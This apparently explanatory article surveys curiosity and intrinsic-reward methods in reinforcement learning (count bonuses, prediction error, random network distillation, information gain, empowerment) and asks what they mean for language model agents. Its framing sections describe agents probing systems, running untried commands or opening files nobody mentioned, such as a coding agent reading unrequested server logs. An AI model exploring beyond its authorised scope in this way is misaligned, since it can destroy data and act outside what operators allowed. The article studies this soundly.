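# Curiosity and exploration in language model agents, and what they mean for safety

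## Why an agent explores

An artificial agent explores when it takes actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A robot explores when it drives into an unmapped room, and so does a program when it runs an unfamiliar command to see its output. An agent needs some exploration to learn anything. For decades, researchers have also built agents whose training rewards novelty, information or control over future events, independent of any task. This work goes by names such as artificial curiosity and intrinsic motivation.

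Developers train language model agents mostly to finish tasks that people set, yet the agents sometimes open files, probe systems or try commands that nobody mentioned. The reason is not obvious, but it matters for safety because these agents act on real computers. An action with an unknown result may destroy data or take the agent outside its *authorised scope*, meaning the systems, data and actions that its operators have allowed. If the cause is a lasting tendency to explore, clearer task instructions may not remove it.

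### States, actions and rewards

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so on its own it can only write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus a *harness*, ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness builds the prompt, processes the model's reply, calls a tool such as a web search or a shell command, and feeds the result back to the model. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing runs until the task is over, without a person steering each step.

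The vocabulary for such loops comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes the basic cycle. At each step, the agent receives a representation of its environment's *state* and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

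*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language model agents. The state is the full condition of the computer or website, most of which the agent cannot see. The agent instead receives observations, such as the output of some code or the HTML of a page. Its actions are pieces of text, including calls to tools. The policy is encoded in the model's parameters and turns the whole history so far into probabilities for the next action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with older chatbot training, in which an episode consisted of one prompt and one reply, so the model could vary little besides its wording. When an episode has many steps, an early action changes what later actions can find, which makes exploration in the full sense possible.

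An agent usually receives reward only during training. The tendencies it shows when working for a customer come from the policy it learned there.

During training, an agent that learns from reward faces a trade-off. It should repeat actions that have produced high reward, but it can discover those actions only by trying ones it has not tried before. Sutton and Barto call these exploitation and exploration, and point out that an agent that does only one of them fails at its task. A robot that collects rubbish, for example, can return to a room where it has found plenty before or try one it has never entered. When outcomes are partly random, the agent must try an action many times to estimate its average reward.

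Designers can leave this trade-off to the task reward or add a reward for exploring. An *extrinsic reward* is a training signal for achieving what the designer wants. An *intrinsic reward* is a training signal computed from what the agent learns, finds new or can control, without reference to a task. According to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023), the formal difference is that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment and does not depend on the agent's past experience. Collecting a key in a video game room gives the same reward on the thousandth visit as on the first, while a novelty bonus shrinks as the room becomes familiar.

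*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) stresses that "intrinsic" describes why an agent acts, not where its reward is located. Sutton and Barto treat all reward, including intrinsic reward, as external to the agent because the agent cannot change it at will.

In practice designers often add the two signals together:

r = α·r_int + β·r_ext

The weights α and β set how much each counts. Designers usually add an intrinsic reward because task rewards can be very rare. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Aubret and colleagues' example, the agent is rewarded only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room, and an agent that acts at random almost never gets that far. A bonus for entering new rooms gives it something to learn from in the meantime. But Sutton and Barto argue that reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A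 chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may capture them and lose the game. An intrinsic reward deliberately departs from this advice, and if α is too large, the agent can keep seeking novelty and neglect the task.

### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards rest on two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity X is, as the average amount of information one needs to learn its value:

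H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

*Mutual information* measures how much, on average, learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that X still has once Y is known. A forecast that calls a fair coin correctly nine times in ten gives about 0.53 bits of information about the result, and a forecast unrelated to the coin gives none. Designers use the same quantity to define *empowerment*, a measure of an agent's control over its future. Neither formula has a term for how good or bad the outcomes are, so a bit about the weather on a distant planet counts as much as a bit about whether a command will erase a disk.

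### Four explanations of one action

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, a small program that checks whether a larger one works. While working, the agent opens a folder of old server logs that the user did not mention. This could have at least four explanations.

The exploration may be *random variation*. The harness usually draws the model's output at random from the probabilities the model assigns, so on a second run the agent might open a different folder or none. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such randomness deliberately, for instance by making an agent occasionally take a random action.

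An agent working on a failing test may open the logs because they might show why the test fails, which is *instrumental exploration*. Or the agent may be showing *persistence in a task*. For example, if the test needs a database and the agent cannot connect to it, the agent may try one unfamiliar method after another, only because the usual one failed. The two overlap, since an agent looking for another way to connect also needs information, but persistence starts with an obstacle rather than an open question.

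Lastly, an agent may have an *exploration drive*, a stable tendency to explore even when exploring does not help the task. Such an agent might open the logs after the test has passed, and would do similar things in other tasks.

| Explanation | What the behaviour depends on | What should make it go away |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Chance in sampling | Repeating the run |
| Instrumental exploration | An open question that bears on the task | Supplying the answer in advance |
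| Persistence in a task | An obstacle | Removing the obstacle |
| Exploration drive | Something still unknown | Leaving nothing new to find |

A single episode will rarely decide between them, and more than one cause can be at work at once.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language model agents "explore stochastically". They say the sampling varies and the model's input text grows while the agent works, but the function that maps text to probabilities stays fixed. They contrast two agents that investigate a new material. One generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other works out what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, then runs the most informative one.

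The contrast is useful, but the fact that a model is a fixed function supports the argument less than it seems to. A textbook Bayesian agent is also a fixed function from history to action, since its starting beliefs and its rule for revising them are set in advance, and it can choose experiments very well. Amayuelas and colleagues concede part of this, granting that a model's predictions can improve as its context fills up. They also hold that where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that there is none.

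### What a test is worth

A numerical example can show the difference between instrumental exploration and a drive to explore. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option that gives a reward of 0.6 and a risky one that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The risky option has an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that has to choose at once takes the safe one.

Suppose the agent can first run a free test that reveals the risky option's payoff. Half the time, the test shows a payoff of 1 and the agent takes the risky option. Otherwise, it takes the safe option for 0.6. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The test adds 0.2, which is also the most payoff the agent should give up to run it.

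Less accurate tests are worth less, and their value runs out before their information does:

| Accuracy of the test | Information carried (bits) | Expected payoff with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0 |

A test that is right 60 per cent of the time carries some information. But even a favourable result raises the risky option's expected payoff only to 0.6, the same as the safe option's, so the agent has no reason to change its choice.

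The statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that making a free observation before choosing has an expected utility at least as high as choosing straight away. The expected utility is strictly higher unless a single option would be best whatever the observation showed. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces earlier versions of the idea to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

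The proof turns on the order of two operations. Let g(k, j) be the probability of test result k times the expected payoff of option j given that result. An agent that chooses now must pick one option for all results, and one that tests first can pick the best option for each:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

In the example, the risky option contributes 0.5 through the good result and 0 through the bad one, while the safe option contributes 0.3 through each. Choosing the same option for both results gives at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, from the safe option. Choosing the risky option after the good result and the safe option after the bad one gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

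The theorem sounds like a platitude, but it needs a good many assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes several of them explicit, and later critics have added to the list:

- The observation is free. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, take this to exclude every cost, including time and lost opportunities.
- Observing does not change the thing observed or the options available. Skyrms's counterexample is a comedy film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago.
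- The agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then take the option with the highest expected utility.
- The decision theory is Savage's, which keeps states of the world separate from the agent's acts. Rival theories on which an act can count as evidence about the state break the result.
- Knowing the answer does not change what the options are worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of a crime novel: a reader who looks up the villain first has spoiled the better of two books.
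- The possible results do not overlap, so that the agent can tell which one it has received.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the last of these with the example of an unmarked clock. Its single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance shows its position only to within one step either way. A bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. Before looking, neither bet is worth taking. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on "even" and loses. The same kind of mistake happens at every position, so the agent does better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can behave like this, because the agent would have to receive evidence without being able to tell which evidence it was.

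Good's theorem assumes, among other things, that gathering information takes no resources and has no side effects. Both assumptions are likely to fail for a language model agent. Every tool call takes time and computation, and an agent that runs a command to find out what it does has already caused its effects. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a general justification for exploring a computer system.

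An agent that explores only for the sake of its task should stop when no possible answer would change its choice, or when getting the answer would lose more payoff than it would gain. An agent that also has a drive to learn may continue. Suppose one agent counts only the payoff and another adds 0.1 for every bit it learns. The perfect test yields one bit, so the first agent would give up as much as 0.2 in payoff to run it, and the second as much as 0.3. If the safe option's payoff rises to 1, the test becomes useless for the task, since nothing can beat the safe option. The first agent would then give up nothing to run the test, but the second would still give up as much as 0.1.

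When someone tries to tell such agents apart by watching them, it matters what the agents give up for information. Ahmed and Salow note that an irrelevant observation is still permissible if the agent gives up nothing to make it, so making one is weak evidence of a drive. Giving something up for useless information is better evidence, though whether information is useless depends on how far ahead one counts. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* points out that intrinsic reward can push an agent to acquire knowledge or skills that have no immediate use but help later. Exploration that doesn't help with the current task may therefore be worthwhile over a hundred tasks.

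### Three senses of "unprompted"

When people call an agent's exploration unprompted, they may mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody told the agent to explore, that nobody trained it to explore, or that exploring did not serve its task.

Whether an agent was instructed to explore depends on the text the model received, so anyone with the full record of that text can check. The harness also constructs prompts, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, so the record has to include those as well as the user's request. A line in a harness prompt about looking around the repository first would count as an instruction even if the user never saw it.

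Training is harder to rule out. Some developers have added curiosity bonuses to the later training of language models. One method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, gives a bonus based on how improbable a response is under the model itself. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this rewards variety in the model's output and involves no prediction about the environment. Even so, it could leave the model with a habit of trying unusual things. Ordinary task reward might do the same. If agents that search widely solve more tasks, training will strengthen wide searching even if nobody intended it. Outsiders seldom see the training records, so there is usually little evidence for a claim that nobody trained an agent to explore.

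Determining whether exploration served the task requires an experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering an agent several actions of similar value to its task and checking whether it prefers the more informative one. The experimenter then removes the intrinsic signal and checks whether the preference disappears. The second step assumes a separate signal that can be switched off, which a trained language model may not have.

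Even in ordinary cases, exploration can be unprompted in one of the three senses but not the others. A coding agent that reads through a program before changing it may not have been told to do so, but it may have learned the habit in training and may fix the bug sooner as a result. Its exploration is unprompted in the sense that nobody asked for it, but shows no sign of a drive. "Unprompted" is best used only to mean that the agent was not instructed to explore, which leaves open what training contributed and whether the exploration was useful.

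## Rewards for novelty, surprise and information gain

Psychologists studied curiosity well before anyone tried to build it into a machine. In the 1960s Daniel Berlyne described it as a drive set off by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity in a stimulus. On his account, which Amayuelas and colleagues summarise, these properties create uncertainty and raise an animal's arousal. The animal looks for information to settle the uncertainty when arousal is too high, and for stimulation when arousal is too low. The drive can be strong. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which monkeys gave up juice to learn about future rewards, and people risked an electric shock to find out how a magic trick worked.

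To reward curiosity, a programmer has to express it as a number. Jürgen Schmidhuber tried two ways, both using a *world model*, a part of the agent that learns to predict the next input from earlier inputs and actions. In 1990, as he later recounted (Schmidhuber, 2010), he made the reward proportional to the world model's prediction errors. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent rewarded for the rate at which its predictions became more reliable, so that it would seek out situations where it expected to learn. In a small artificial environment with some randomness, this agent could outdo earlier ones that trained their world models by random search.

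Improvement in prediction is harder to compute than prediction error, and when researchers returned to curiosity with large neural networks, many used the 1990 version, which rewards error. A good deal of later work addresses the problems this caused.

### Two coins

Suppose an agent can flip either of two coins. It knows that one is fair. The other is a trick coin, equally likely to be double-headed or double-tailed, and the agent doesn't know which.

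Before the first flip, the agent should give heads a probability of one half for either coin. The fair coin is as unpredictable on the thousandth flip as on the first, and the agent has nothing to learn from it. The agent learns everything there is to know about the trick coin from a single flip. If the aim is to learn, a good reward for curiosity would lead the agent to flip the trick coin once and never flip the fair coin.

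### Counting visits

The simplest reward for novelty depends only on how often the agent has been somewhere before:

r = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Some researchers use 1/n(s), which falls faster. Gruaz and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the fraction of time the agent has spent in the state. They show that an agent maximising this reward over a long enough horizon spreads its visits almost evenly across all states.

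Counting doesn't distinguish the two coins well. After 100 flips, the fair coin has shown each face about 50 times, so the bonus for seeing either is about 0.14. The trick coin has shown the same face 100 times, for a bonus of 0.10, even though the agent had nothing left to learn about it after the first flip.

Counting also works only when states recur, and when an agent sees a video game as pixels, most screens appear only once. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes one remedy, the *pseudo-count*. A program learns to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens so far, and derives a count from how much the estimate changes when that screen appears. A new screen that resembles familiar ones can therefore have a positive count. In 2016, an agent with a bonus based on pseudo-counts reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level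 of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which random play almost never earns any reward.

### Prediction error

Schmidhuber's 1990 reward depends on what the agent expected. One form is the *surprisal* of the next observation o′, given the current observation o and the action a:

r = −log₂ p(o′ | o, a)

The fair coin has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit on every flip, while the trick coin has 1 bit on the first flip and 0 bits after that. Neural network versions usually replace surprisal with the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations.

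One would expect a drive to explore to fade once an agent has nothing new left to find. A drive for surprise needn't fade, because average surprise is the sum of two quantities:

H(O) = I(O;θ) + H(O|θ)

O is the next observation, and θ stands for the facts about the environment that are unknown to the agent. I(O;θ) is how much the agent can expect to learn about θ from the observation. It comes from *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce. H(O|θ) is *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew θ. For the fair coin the sum is 1 = 0 + 1, and for the first flip of the trick coin it is 1 = 1 + 0. An agent rewarded for the total has no reason to prefer either coin on that flip, and afterwards it should keep choosing the fair one.

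If a maze contains a television showing static, an agent that maximises prediction error may do better by watching it than by walking on, because no frame of the static is predictable. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*. A count bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, has a similar weakness. The bonus soon shrinks for a coin flip, which has only two outcomes, but a screen of static almost never repeats exactly, so each frame counts as a first visit.

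Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to keep prediction error and filter out the noise. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The position of each leaf is close to unpredictable, so an agent that predicts raw pixels stays interested indefinitely, although the leaves have no bearing on anything it does. Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* predicts a compressed summary of the image instead. To learn what belongs in the summary, a network looks at the summaries of two successive images and works out which action the agent took in between. It therefore needs whatever the action changed, and can do without the leaves. Another network predicts the next summary from the current one and the action, and its error is the reward:

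r = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the summary of the next image, φ̂(s′) is the prediction, and η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*. The only task reward was for reaching a vest, which was 270 steps from the start by the shortest route. An agent with the module learned to reach it every time, while an agent with no curiosity bonus never did. When they replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise, the agent with the module still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had coped with the ordinary maze. This was a mild form of the problem because the agent's actions didn't affect the noise.

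Pathak and colleagues gave their agent no reward from the game in *Super Mario Bros.* It got through more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest it learned this because an agent that dies sees only a small, familiar part of the game. It could not get past a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

It matters whether such training produces a general tendency to explore or only habits suited to one place. When Pathak and colleagues ran the Level 1 agent unchanged on Level 3, which looks similar, it covered an average distance of 319. An agent trained from scratch on Level 3, for more than three times as long, covered only 42. On Level 2, a night scene, the Level 1 agent covered only 32. Some skill carried over, but this seems to have depended on how the level looked. Further curiosity training on Level 3 made the Level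 1 agent worse. It got stuck at a hard point, its reward fell to almost nothing, and its policy slowly deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare loosely to boredom.

*Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes similarly short-lived behaviours in simulated robots. With prediction error as the only reward, a robot arm learned to pick up cubes, carry them and balance them on their edges, and a humanoid learned to stand on one foot and to sit down without falling. But as the arm kept lifting a red cube, for example, the world model learned to predict the result and the reward shrank. Training then moved the policy on to something else, which overwrote the lifting. Groth and colleagues saved snapshots during training. An agent with five of these as ready-made skills learned to lift the cube on request about as fast as one with a hand-designed series of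 rewards.

So an agent trained with a curiosity reward won't necessarily seek novelty after training. It may keep only the behaviour that was novel when training stopped. The Level 3 result is some evidence that agents can retain more than that, but it comes from a single pair of similar levels.

### Fifty-four environments and a television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of Pong in which the agent controlled both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The researchers recorded game scores but never used them in training. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because staying alive is enough to score well in many games and the signal would have revealed part of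 the task.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four ways of representing the screen. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Summaries from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, worked reasonably well but were somewhat unstable. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games when it used the inverse-model summaries of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and in 70 per cent when it used summaries from an untrained network with random weights.

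A Mario agent with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses. In Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the agent learned to score because the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated, and so harder to predict, as bricks disappear. It learned to stay alive because losing resets the wall to a pattern it can already predict.

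Burda and colleagues explain that a reward for novelty is a fair substitute for the score because game designers lay out their games so that progress brings new sights. There is no reason to expect novelty to track success in environments that aren't designed this way. Even in Atari, the curious agent failed to beat random play in about a quarter of the games, and in a few, such as *Ice Hockey*, it did worse. The agent's apparent caution also depends on the game's design. With the end-of-game signal removed, death is only another transition, and the agent avoids it because it leads back to the start of the game, which is already familiar. The same reward would favour dying if it led somewhere new.

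Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms with a task reward in the farthest one. An agent without curiosity never found the reward in any trial, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a noisy television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently if training ran long enough.

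The inverse-model summaries didn't protect the agent this time. They probably kept the changes in the picture because the agent now caused them by pressing the button, which made them useful for working out which action it had taken. This method easily filters out movement the agent doesn't cause, such as leaves blowing in a breeze, but not a television the agent controls with a remote.

### Random network distillation

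Prediction error can be high for several reasons. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues list four:

- The agent has seen too few similar examples.
- The thing to predict is random.
- The model lacks some necessary information, or is too simple to fit the pattern.
- Training has failed to find the best predictor that the model could represent.

Only a lack of examples is a reason to explore. Their method changes the prediction problem so that randomness and a lack of information or capacity can't contribute. It uses two neural networks. The *target* network f has random weights that never change, and it turns any observation x into a list of numbers. The *predictor* network f̂ trains on the observations the agent collects and learns to reproduce the target's output. Its remaining error is the reward:

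r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor tends to match the target's meaningless output well for the kinds of observation it has often met and badly for unfamiliar ones. Its error can therefore stand in for a count of how often it has met similar observations, even when those observations are images.

For the coins, the target has one fixed output for a picture of heads and another for a picture of tails. After enough flips, the predictor can match both outputs, and the reward for flipping the fair coin falls towards zero. This happens even though each flip is still unpredictable, because the predictor receives the picture of the result before it predicts the target's output. Like a count, the method doesn't distinguish a coin from which the agent can learn nothing from one about which it has just learned all it can.

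Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with ordinary prediction error, and with no bonus at all, on six games in which reward is rare. These are the average final scores in four of them:

| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Private Eye* | *Venture* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
| Prediction error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
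| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

The bonus made little difference in the other two games, *Gravitar* and *Solaris*. The result for *Montezuma's Revenge* was the best any method had achieved without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One run visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level.

In that game, the agent with ordinary prediction error did worse than the one with no bonus. Burda and colleagues watched it and found that this was because it was walking back and forth between two rooms. The game software was set to repeat the previous action at random, so an agent standing on the boundary could not predict whether its next step would take it across. The large-scale study, published two months earlier, had reported no such problem in its games and had to add a television to produce it, whereas the noise here had not been added for that purpose.

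An agent trained with random network distillation often began interacting with dangerous objects once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations still count as new because they are hard to get into and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, a bonus for rarity will tend to favour places where danger keeps the agent from spending much time.

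They had also set up the training so that losing the game did not cut off future intrinsic reward. They reasoned, sensibly for a video game, that a player who dies trying a risky jump towards a secret room loses little except the time it takes to get back, and that an agent that treats death as the end of all reward will be too cautious to explore.

The bonus worked well for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but poorly for long plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To finish the level, the agent must leave two easy doors shut and save two keys for the last two doors. It rarely did, because opening a door brings an immediate reward.

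### Information gain

Count bonuses and random network distillation lose interest in the fair coin eventually. A reward for information gain has none to begin with. It measures how far an observation o moves the agent's beliefs about the unknown facts θ. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, of the beliefs after the observation from the beliefs before it:

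IG(o) = Σ p(θ|o) log₂ [ p(θ|o) / p(θ) ]

The sum runs over every hypothesis θ that the agent considers. For the trick coin there are two, each with probability one half. If the first flip shows heads, the probability of "double-headed" rises to 1 and that of the other hypothesis falls to 0, so the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Tails also gives 1 bit. Later flips don't change the agent's beliefs, so their gain is zero. For the fair coin the agent has only one hypothesis, which has probability 1 before and after every flip, so the gain is always log₂(1/1) = 0.

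An agent has to choose its action before it sees the result, so it has to judge each action by the average information gain over the possible results. This average is the mutual information I(O;θ), the part of surprise that the agent can learn from. An agent that maximises it runs the experiment it expects to change its beliefs most. Theorists have studied agents with no other goal, known as knowledge-seeking agents.

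Most things lie somewhere between the two coins. If a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the first flip has an expected information gain of about 0.28 bits, and the hundred-and-first about 0.007. An agent seeking information gain would gradually lose interest, even if the coin turned out to be fair and every flip remained a surprise.

Information gain is hard to compute because the agent needs a probability for every hypothesis. This is easy for a coin but impossible to do exactly for a large neural network. Hou and colleagues note that the usual approximations take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images. In Pathak and colleagues' *Doom* maze, one such approximation averaged 46 per cent, while the Intrinsic Curiosity Module reached 100 per cent. The two ran on different learning algorithms, however, so this wasn't a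 controlled comparison.

A substitute that takes less compute is to train several world models on the same data and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. Models trained on enough flips of a fair coin all give heads a probability of one half, so their predictions agree even though none can predict the next flip.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 reward avoids probabilities over hypotheses by measuring what the model has in fact learned:

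r = (prediction error before learning) − (prediction error after learning)

If the error is surprisal, a flip of the fair coin scores 1 bit before the model updates and 1 bit after, so the progress is zero. The first flip of the trick coin scores 1 bit before and 0 after, a progress of 1 bit. On the coins, learning progress and information gain give the same answers:

| Reward | Fair coin, 1st flip | Fair coin, 100th flip | Trick coin, 1st flip | Trick coin, 100th flip | Television static, in the long run |
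|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, 1/√n | 1 | about 0.14 | 1 | 0.10 | Stays at 1, as no frame repeats |
| Prediction error (surprisal, bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Stays high |
| Random network distillation | High | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | Falls only as far as the predictor generalises to new frames |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Falls to 0 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Falls to 0 |

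Information gain and learning progress differ when the learner has limits. For example, an ideal reasoner could gain information from a sequence of numbers that looks random but follows a complicated rule. A network too small to find the rule makes no progress, so an agent rewarded for progress moves on. This is usually desirable, but the agent may also give up on a subject where progress comes only after long effort.

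In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Hou and colleagues estimate it with two networks: a world model that updates at regular intervals, and an error model that learns to predict how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. The prediction serves as an average because a single old error might be small by luck, which could make the reward negative even though the model had learned something.

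Hou and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is never less than a fixed multiple of it. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that, because a place with less information to gain could still earn a higher reward than a place with more.

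Their experiments are a better guide. One uses a standard simulation of a car in a valley, to which they added a control that freezes the car and feeds the agent random numbers, in effect a television with a remote. They measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered:

| Reward | Coverage without the noise control | Coverage with it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
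| Disagreement between models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model summaries | 91% | 13% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |

Prediction error on inverse-model summaries, which the Intrinsic Curiosity Module uses, collapsed, as Burda and colleagues' maze would suggest. Random network distillation lost more than a third of its coverage despite its deterministic target, probably because a fresh set of random numbers is an unfamiliar input. Learning progress lost least, but it trailed disagreement between models by about 15 points in the noiseless version, and its lead in the noisy one is small compared with the variation between the five runs. Methods that are robust to noise seem to do somewhat worse without it. In a simulated three-room maze, too, a different method narrowly came first until Hou and colleagues added noise.

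### Six rewards compared

In experiments with neural networks, it is unclear whether a failure is due to the reward or to the network's approximation. Gruaz and colleagues avoided this problem by using environments of only 100 states, where an agent can count every transition exactly and plan from those counts. They used a program to generate mazes of corridors and four kinds of room. A *sink* has many one-way routes leading in, and a *source* has many leading out. In a *stochastic* room, an action may take the agent to a random neighbouring state. A *neutral* room has no special feature. They varied the branching of the maze and the number and size of the rooms to produce 135 classes of environment, and tested every reward on 100 mazes from each class.

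Three of the five rewards were novelty, surprise and information gain. The fourth combined surprise with a bonus for varying actions. The fifth favoured states that were hard to reach from anywhere except the agent's current state. It was a simple form of empowerment, the measure of control, and agents that sought it explored poorly.

Gruaz and colleagues scored the agents on three possible purposes of curiosity. *State discovery* is how much of the environment the agent has found. *Model accuracy* is how close its estimated transition probabilities are to the true ones. *Uniform visitation* is how evenly it spreads its time across the environment. This matters when the environment changes, because an agent that abandons a region will miss anything new that appears there.

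On average over the 135 classes, information gain was the best reward for state discovery and model accuracy, and novelty was the best for uniform visitation. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best score on all three measures. The pattern held when the researchers hid a task reward in the maze. Agents seeking information gain were quickest to find a reward present from the start and to reach one that appeared after 2,000 steps at an announced location. Agents seeking novelty did best when the late reward was not announced.

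The results behind these averages differed greatly between environments. When the maze was a single long corridor and many actions led back to a sink, novelty-seekers were among the best at discovering states, while agents seeking surprise or information gain kept trying untested actions and falling into the sink. When the researchers changed the corridor into a branching tree, novelty-seekers dropped to near the bottom because they headed for states they knew to be rare and left side branches untried. An experiment in one maze can therefore make almost any of these rewards look best. Gruaz and colleagues also gave all the agents perfect memory and tuned how randomly each one acted, separately for every combination of reward, objective and type of environment, so the rankings show what each reward can do under favourable conditions.

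The study also shows what agents do once they have learned everything. In mazes that contained all four kinds of room, surprise-seekers ended up spending much of their time in the stochastic room, the equivalent of the fair coin. Novelty-seekers kept circulating evenly, because the logarithmic reward always makes a neglected state attractive again. Agents seeking information gain drifted into acting at random, because no action could give them new information. Leaving an agent with nothing new to find would therefore weaken only the drive for information gain.

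While an agent is still learning, surprise and information gain are hard to tell apart. When Gruaz and colleagues computed both rewards along the path of a randomly moving agent that was still learning, the correlation between them was at least 0.87. An unfamiliar action usually produces both, so they differ mainly when the agent already knows the probability of each outcome but the outcome is still random.

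## Empowerment as a measure of control

Rewards for novelty, surprise and information gain depend on what an agent has yet to find out, but another kind of intrinsic reward depends on what it could do. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a measure of success that would suit any organism or machine. They summed up their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account have little in common physically, but each increases the options available. Players of the board game Othello similarly came to value *mobility*, the number of moves open to them.

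Counting the available actions would be a poor measure of options, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated an agent's actions as a message sent through the environment to the agent's own sensors. Engineers call the most information that a channel can carry its *capacity*. *Empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor readings:

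E = max I(Aₜⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum taken over p(aₜⁿ)

- Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions that starts at time t. The number n is the *horizon*.
- Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors show n steps later. Many later papers use the state of the environment instead.
- I is mutual information, here the amount that the final reading reveals about which sequence the agent chose.
- p(aₜⁿ) gives the probability of choosing each possible sequence. The maximum is the highest value of I that any such set of probabilities can produce.

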